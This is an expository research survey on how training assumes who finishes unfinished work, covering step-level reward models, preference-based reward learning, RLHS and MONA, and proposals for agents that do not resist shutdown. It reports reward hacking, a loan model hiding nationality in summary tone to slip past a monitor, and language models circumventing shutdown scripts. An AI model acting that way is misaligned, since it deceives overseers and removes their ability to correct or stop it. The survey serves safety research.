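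Several agents also have to choose the *same* equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each have a consistent forecast and still collide, if one expects both to keep left and the other expects both to keep right. Wyeth and colleagues' agents choose the same equilibrium because they all consult one oracle, which has in effect chosen for them. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

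## From 2022: scoring the unfinished work of language models

A forecast also shapes behaviour when trainers use it as a reward. If trainers teaching a language model to write proofs reward only correct finished proofs, an attempt with one bad step in ten gets the same reward as nonsense. To reward individual steps, they have to estimate after each step how likely the proof is to end up correct, which depends on who finishes it. A half-finished proof might be almost certain to succeed if an expert takes over but almost certain to fail if the model continues.

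### Finishing each solution many times

Early methods relied on people to grade each step, which was slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the graders with a second language model, the completer. After each step of a solution, the completer finished the problem eight times, and a program compared its answers with the known one. This is a rollout with the completer as the base policy. The step's "soft" score is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its "hard" score is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

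Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the hard scores, then used it to train other models. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. When they scored only whole solutions, Mistral-7B reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring individual steps added about two points on each set.

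A step's score depends on the completer as well as the step. If a completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the mistake has a 34% chance of getting a good hard score with four completions and a 57% chance with eight. When Wang and colleagues graded 160 steps by hand, hard scores from four completions matched their grades 86% of the time, and agreement fell with more completions. Larger completers produced scores closer to the human grades, and Wang and colleagues expected stronger ones to do better still.

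### Why a better finisher can give worse scores

Trainers also want scores that help the model improve, so agreement with human grades is not the only test. Suppose three finishers each take over after a good step and after a bad one. The last column shows how many completions each finisher needs after each step for the difference to reach twice its typical sampling error.

| Finisher | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference | Completions needed |
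|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 94% | 1 point | About 4,200 |
| Middling | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 10 |
| Weak | 2% | 1% | 1 point | About 1,200 |

Having a model finish the work from a given step distinguishes good steps from bad ones with a reasonable amount of compute only if the model is of middling ability. A strong model corrects the bad steps, while a weak one fails even when the step it starts from is good.

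Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built a training method on this observation. They call the finisher a "prover", μ, and score a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of success. They add this to the chance that the model in training, π, will succeed if it continues by itself:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)\,]$$

Here *s* is the solution so far, *a* is the next step, and α is the weight on the prover's score. The first term is calculated under the on-policy assumption, and the bracketed term under the assumption that another policy takes over.

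Using the model as its own prover would add nothing in ordinary training, because the standard update already compares each step with what the model would achieve on average. The prover therefore has to differ from the model. Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps more when its scores vary more between the steps the model might take, and less when the steps useful to it differ from those useful to the model. For example, a prover that solves problems with geometry might reward a diagram that the model cannot use.

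One convenient prover is the model itself, making several attempts and keeping the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one, a difference of 15 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances are 59% and 19%, a difference of about 40 points. With 32 attempts, they are 99.9% and 81%, a difference of only 19 points. In search tests with a small Gemma model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

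Setlur and colleagues tested their method on MATH with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Searches that used the new scores were over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model. In reinforcement learning, adding the scores raised accuracy by over 6% compared with outcome rewards alone and required five to six times fewer samples. A weaker prover sometimes worked better. In searches, the largest model gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size, and in reinforcement learning the 2-billion-parameter prover was best for both models they trained.

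They also tried rewarding steps by a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so each rephrasing received a high score, when the progress score would have given it about zero.

### What people assume when they compare unfinished behaviour

Trainers often learn a reward function from people's choices. A person sees two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program searches for a reward function that would explain many such choices. Most of these programs assume that people add up the rewards earned within each piece and ignore what comes after.

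Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing so far, while the second has been penalised for the scrape, yet most people would surely prefer the second clip.

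Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part, this shortfall, or regret, is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - [\,\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\,]$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The first car starts in safety, worth 0, and ends just before an unavoidable crash, worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts where the best driver would still scrape the wall, worth −1, and ends in safety, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

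In a grid-based delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did, and agents trained on the assumption that people judge by regret behaved more as people wanted. But judging by regret requires recognising the best continuation, which is less likely in subjects the judge does not know well. A judge could instead imagine how this particular agent would continue. If an expert could finish a proof in two lines but the model always gets those lines wrong, the proof looks promising to a judge who imagines the best continuation and hopeless to one who imagines the model's. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how they are asked. Trainers who don't say which they want may therefore get a mixture.

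### Mistaking a promising position for a reward

If people's choices take the future into account but the program assumes that they don't, the program treats anticipated value as reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when people's choices follow regret, the program learns an approximation of each action's "optimal advantage", which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. If it learns these numbers exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm, because the most an agent can collect is 0 at every step, which it gets by always taking the best action.

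Small errors can matter more. If the program overestimates the actions around a loop, so that each lap appears to earn 0.1, the agent can gain more by circling forever than by finishing its task. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step, without adding up future advantages, avoids accumulating these errors. Knox and colleagues note that chatbot training often does something similar by scoring each reply separately. Scoring this way looks short-sighted if the scores are rewards, but it is reasonable if they are advantages, which already account for the future.

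The danger is greater if the program learns the value of being in a particular state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this with a three-state example, which can be pictured as a robot looking for vaults. Each step of searching earns nothing and has a 1% chance of finding a vault. Standing at the vault for a step loses 1, and opening it earns 100. The robot then has to search again. On average, finding and opening a vault takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

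People watching the robot are right to prefer seeing it at a vault, so suppose the learned reward for standing there is 5 instead of −1.

| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Open each vault and search again | 105 ÷ 102 ≈ 1.03 | 99 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.97 |
| Stay at the first vault | 5 | −1 |

The robot stays at the first vault forever, which is the worst thing it could do. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach again. They also prove that a standard learning method, given enough comparisons of single steps, learns the value function itself, up to a constant.

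Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that gets credit when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring no more credit, so the therapist keeps repeating the one-minute exercise. Similarly, if people reward an agent for steps towards switching itself off, it may stay on to keep taking them. The therapist and shutdown examples are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state case, but the ladder problem occurred in a game that wasn't designed to produce it.

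One remedy is to model the judge's foresight explicitly. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a method that models each choice as depending on both the rewards within a clip and the value of where the clip ends, and learns the two separately. A person who prefers that a robot walk towards a treasure then need not be assigning any reward to the walk itself. But separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in the vault example a small error is enough to cause the problem.

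### Replacing the judge's forecast with hindsight

So far the judge's forecast has been honest, even if the program misread it. An assistant can also influence the forecast. For example, a shopping assistant that people rate before their purchase arrives can earn a high rating by making the product sound better than it is.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Their assistant recommends products, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and another simulation shows, for example, whether the television has 8K resolution. The judge then compares two such interactions. During training, a language model played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the assistant cannot gain by exaggerating what a product does as long as the simulation determines this without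 using the assistant's claims.

They tested the resulting models with 200 people. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature had a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product had a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
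| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally (first row) until they learned what they had bought. The experiment covers a simple kind of advice, in which one purchase reveals whether the assistant told the truth. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

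### Replacing the outcome with a forecast

Outcomes can also mislead, because an agent that acts over several steps may influence how its later work is scored. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore removed later rewards from training. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

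where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them only from the overseer's approval of each step. It gains nothing by preparing an exploit that will pay off later.

In one test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then used its summary to accept or reject them. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality imposed almost no penalties. With MONA, changing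 the nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests. In a small grid world, an ordinary agent blocked a camera with one box so it could score twice, while the MONA agent just pushed one box into the hole.

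Under MONA, the overseer still has to decide who will finish the work. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, shown in the table roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Who finishes the task | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast | The overseer | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Overseer's forecast | The agent | Rules out good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
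| Forecast from a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Either | The predictor may foresee an exploit and count it as success |
| Simulated or real outcome | The overseer | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Simulated outcome | The agent | Most incentives for exploits return |
| Real outcome | The agent | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

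They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. They also tested approval from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd, with a fixed model making the loan decision. The exploit came back when the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality, even though the two models weren't planning together. Sampled completions are less risky in mathematics, where a bad step can't change the right answer, than in work where an early step can influence the judge.

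### Which prediction the agent can corrupt

RLHS and MONA take opposite approaches because they address different ways of gaming a score. Liang and colleagues distrust scores based on forecasts because an assistant can talk people into expecting too much, while Farquhar and colleagues distrust scores based on outcomes because an agent can arrange for a bad plan to score well.

Each method fails in the case the other handles. If a shopping assistant falsely promises 8K resolution and the overseer believes it, MONA rewards the lie because it takes only one step. If the loan model's reward depends on matching the biased records, showing the judge those results in hindsight, as RLHS does, rewards hidden discrimination. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that, for future systems that exceed human abilities, it will be safer to keep foresight and find other ways to catch deception within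 a single step.

This argument is stronger for agents that take many actions nobody can follow than for a shopping assistant whose claims are easy to check. However, MONA would struggle to find something like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

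### Asking a model for a high score

Another approach needs no step scores. Trainers label records of past behaviour with their final results and teach a model to predict the next action from the situation and the result. To use the model, they ask for the actions that go with a high score. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is a well-known example. If β stands for the mixture of policies that produced the records, the model chooses an action with probability

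$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{P_\beta(a \mid s)\, P_\beta(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

The chance of success after each action assumes that those same policies continue.

With this method, a lucky result can look like skill. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the prize is 9, the risky action loses 0.5 on average. But every record with a score of 9 contains the risky action, so a model asked for a score of 9 always takes the risk. People who compare only results make the same mistake. They prefer a win to the safe result whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the risk is worthwhile only when the prize is 11.

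The assumption about who continues the work causes a separate error. Suppose software agents have tried two ways of dealing with a fault, each in half of the records. Restarting the program cures it 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. Finding the cause allows a repair that always works, but only 30% of the agents that found the cause made that repair. A model asked for success restarts the program with probability 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 2/3. If it finds the cause instead, it then makes the right repair, because every successful record in which an agent found the cause includes that repair. The model therefore succeeds 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 73% of the time, compared with 45% in the records and the 100% it could achieve by always finding the cause.

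Averaging the results of each action removes the effect of luck in the bet example, where the risky action then scores −0.5. In the repair example, restarting averages 60% and finding the cause averages 30%, so the model always restarts and its success rate falls to 60%. Q-learning would avoid this error if the records contained enough of the right repairs.

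## From 2023: proposals for agents that do not resist shutdown

What an agent loses when people switch it off depends on what it would have done with the remaining time. Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that a wide class of competent agents will therefore interfere with their own shutdown button. Several designs avoid this result by dropping one of its premises. Other work treats a button press as the choice of a person who may know something the agent doesn't.

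### Preventing, leaving or causing a press

Thornley's agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2. The probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one.

- Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
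- Cause: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

Preventing the shutdown button from being pressed gains the agent 3.2. Thornley's first theorem generalises this result. Under its premises, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably try to get it pressed.

The value of 10 is a forecast. Under a premise called backward induction, the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step after each action and outcome, then uses these predictions to value its present options. This is the on-policy assumption. An agent that expected to waste the extra time might value continuing at only 2, and would then have no reason to prevent the press, even if it could earn 10 by working.

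The second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer whenever shutdown comes at the same time. It might discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short history or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short history with a long one. If the agent can rank any two prospects or count them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent between the histories in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one history to the other, which may give it a reason to interfere with the button.

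An agent needs patience to be of much use. But the third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with its shutdown, so the sacrifice may not deter it. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will also give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101.

The table shows which premise each design gives up. Completeness belongs to the second and third theorems, and the others to the first.

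| Premise | What it requires | Design that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The ranking of two prospects does not depend on what else is available | Utility indifference |
| Backward induction | The agent values its options by what it predicts will really follow | Safe interruptibility; Hudson's transformation |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent may care whether someone presses the button, but not whether it tried to interfere | Nayebi's ranked objectives |
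| Completeness | The agent ranks any two prospects or counts them as exactly equal | Thornley's equal-length preferences |

The first theorem also assumes that the agent has consistent rankings and prefers better chances of a better outcome. Thornley doubts that giving up these assumptions would help.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time. Such an agent always chooses the better of two equally long histories, but chooses at random between two of different lengths.

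Thornley responds to the concern that such an agent would resist shutdown half of the time by arguing that a competent agent never regards any time of shutdown as impossible. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities, and the agent can compare the two options one length at a time. In one of Thornley's examples, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's free flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference between lengths should not give anything up to make one of them more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

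Another example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting costs it one paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

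Neutrality alone does not settle choices where one option is better for short histories and another for long ones. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, under which the agent picks the option *X* with the highest

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)$$

Here $X_l$ is what the option yields if the history has length *l*, and $u_l$ is its utility. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. The agent can predict accurately what it will do in a history of each length, but it plans as if it could not affect when it will be shut down.

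This still allows investment. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step, if it is still running. With equal weights on the two possible run lengths, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. That is sensible if it will almost certainly keep running, but it would also invest if its chance of reaching the next step were only 1%, when investing earns an average of three cents. Designers can train in different weights, but the weights will not change when the agent learns that shutdown is near.

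The argument also depends on resistance having some disadvantage for the agent, because a neutral agent might otherwise resist at random. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal, and that people can add further disadvantages.

A harder exception arises if the agent would take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful. It might then expect 10 paperclips from resisting and surviving, against 3 from allowing shutdown and surviving, so resisting is no longer worse at every length. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, that effort raises the agent's chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This answer is less reassuring if the agent can disable its shutdown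 switch with very little effort.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in this way. An agent plays the same small grid world many times, collecting coins before shutdown. In each run it can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward for a coin of value *c* in run *i* is

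$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *m* is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *a* is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The first factor discourages repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that chose the long run twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times the basic reward for switching. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can either way.

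*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to neural networks and tested them on new grids. The agents collected 74% of the coin value available at the lengths they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for agents trained in the ordinary way with the same two algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random helped prevent overfitting. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split, the new agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, and the ordinary agents scored 0.

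A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a harder test of two small language models. The models had been trained on choices between guaranteed outcomes, but in the test they could accept lower scores to change the probabilities of shutdown. In one question, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of early shutdown, with a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, with a draft scoring 9. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by 1. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximises its expected score would make the effort, while a neutral one would not.

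| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training generalised to a kind of choice it had not included, which supports Thornley's argument. But a neutral agent should never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and models that choose according to these probabilities would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths, so it may have learned partly to avoid anything related to shutdown. All of these were multiple-choice questions with stated probabilities, so they don't test how an agent would behave if it had to notice for itself that it could delay its shutdown.

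### Scoring actions as if no update will come

In *Defining corrigible and useful goals* (2025), Hudson keeps the agent's preferences complete but changes the prediction used to score its actions. For each action, the agent predicts the reward it would earn if it could reject any goal update or shutdown without penalty. This prediction is the action's score, even if the agent then accepts the update. Cullen and colleagues describe the method as training agents to act as if they can freely reject shutdown requests, but to accept those requests when they come.

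In the earlier example, continuing is worth 10 and the score assumes that the agent continues, so leaving the button alone scores 10. If preventing a press takes effort that lowers the score by 0.1, preventing it scores 9.9. Causing a press has no advantage either. The agent also chooses each action only for that action's score, so it gains nothing by arranging for higher predictions later.

The assumed continuation is off-policy, because the real agent will accept the update and stop pursuing its present goal. Thornley doubted that an agent without backward induction could be useful, since it would not think even one step ahead. Hudson's agent can plan many steps ahead, but it plans for a future without updates. Like the agent in Holtman's car factory, it therefore has no reason to save its work for a successor or otherwise prepare for a change it knows is coming, unless the designers reward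 that separately. Trainers can check its predictions only in runs where no update happens, so the predictions may be least reliable in the situations that lead people to intervene.

### When the press is a person's choice

In all of these designs, the button press happens to the agent with some probability. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead gives the decision to a person. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The robot and the person want the same outcome, but only the person knows whether the action is good.

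Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The robot keeps the switch working because the person's decision carries information it lacks. This avoids Thornley's result without giving up any of the premises, because Thornley assumes a setting where interfering with the button changes only the chance of a press, not how well things go if the agent stays on. Here, disabling the switch makes staying on worse on average, because the robot then also stays on when the action is bad.

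The robot's incentive to wait depends on how uncertain it is and how reliable the person is. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 9*e*, which is more than acting is worth when *e* is below about 44%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only if *e* is below about 4%. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by modelling the shutdown problem as a similar game in which the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown.

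*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. An AI assistant doesn't know the version but can see whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

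| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. The person then does best to stop the code on version 1.0, where running it would average −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where running it averages 2. The overall average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, the highest they can achieve. So an assistant that has exactly the person's goals and works with a perfectly rational person should sometimes bypass the off switch.

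Each player's policy here is the best response to the other's, so this result uses the equilibrium assumption. An assistant that expected the person to decide differently might be wrong to run the legacy code.

If the assistant could report which kind of code it saw, the person could choose correctly every time, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can communicate everything it observes, or if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. They also give cases in which partial measures, such as a better-informed person, a less-informed assistant or a limited channel between them, make the assistant defer less often under the best policy.

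### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's 2025 proposal deals with this game by giving the agent additional goals. In order of priority, the agent's five objectives are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing the task. The fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that gains on lower ones cannot make up for violating a higher one.

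Nayebi's agent can foresee a press accurately and plan for the best continuation under all five objectives. In the first example, it still recognises that preventing the press would gain 3.2 in task reward, but it would lose more than that by interfering. When the deletion assistant sees legacy code, running it at once averages 1 and waiting averages −0.5. Any penalty above 1.5 for bypassing the person therefore makes the assistant wait, which lowers the average payoff from 7/4 to 1.

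Nayebi proves that agents with these objectives are corrigible in a single round of the partially observed game. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. If the agent has learned its objectives with small errors and plans slightly imperfectly, the theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation but does not rule one out. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the safety conditions.

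Large weights can also make an agent refuse useful work because of small risks. If losing access to the switch has a utility of −100, a 6% chance of damaging it outweighs a task worth 5. The ranking partly answers one of Thornley's objections to training agents against manipulation, that the aversion might be too weak to resist an unusually tempting opportunity. It does less to answer the other, that the aversion might be too narrow. An agent trained not to block a button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. The theorems apply only if the learned objectives cover such cases.

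### Thorstad's critique

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether these remedies are needed. It criticizes the use of shutdown theorems in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. These arguments work only if agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to catastrophe and people had asked them to stop.

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem does not establish this because it leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found and still drop it when told to. A request is also evidence. Suppose it convinces the agent in the first example that continuing has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, less than the 2 from shutdown, so the agent prefers shutdown. An agent that values doing what people ask may also object to interfering with a shutdown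 they requested.

Both replies depend on the agent caring about what people want or about the disaster they fear. Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for agents that don't. Warning an agent that values only paperclips about harm to people wouldn't change its behavior unless the harm would also affect paperclip production. Thorstad answers that failing to align an agent perfectly is very different from producing one so unconcerned that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair objection to treating the theorem as evidence that such agents are likely, but a weaker reason to do without a safeguard, which can be worth having even if the failure is improbable.

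The second target is an argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states that training never covered. For any reward function that favours shutdown, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. The new function fits the training equally well, and a patient enough agent that follows it does not shut down. If both functions are equally likely, the agent shuts down with probability at most one half, and this probability falls as the number of states it can keep revisiting grows.

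Thorstad objects that training constrains behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, will know not to steal an albino snake either. This is a strong objection to assuming that all the reward functions are equally likely. But successful generalisation in common situations is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in rare ones, and Thorstad accepts that agents may need more experience of shutdown requests in training.

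The other half of the critique is that an agent can get a perfect score for usefulness while giving up most of what was available, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length the agent chose. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a neutral one averages 3. If the long run's coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral one averages 51. With two lengths, the neutral agent keeps at least half of what the ordinary agent collects, but with ten it might keep only about a tenth.

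Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who reasons that they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax argument fails because the person prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent does not prefer a long history to a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

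The users may well prefer the long history, though, and they bear the loss. The best reply is that users can keep the agent running themselves, and that outside simple grids the agent compares options across the same possible lifespans rather than choosing its lifespan at random, so it can make long-term investments. It is unknown whether this keeps the loss small, since Cullen and colleagues left tests of usefulness in the ordinary sense to later work.

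### What shutdown tests of language models reveal

Thorstad also reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study of three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply.

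These results do not show which continuation the models assume, because different assumptions can lead to the same action. A model might disable the shutdown script because it correctly predicts that it would solve the remaining problems if allowed to continue, or because it overestimates how well it would do. It might also make no forecast and treat the original task as the more important instruction. The large effect of rewording fits this last explanation but doesn't rule out the others. A more informative test would keep the instructions fixed and vary how well the model would do if it continued. A model that forecasts its own conduct accurately should resist less when it is likely to fail, while one that assumes the best possible conduct should resist just as much.
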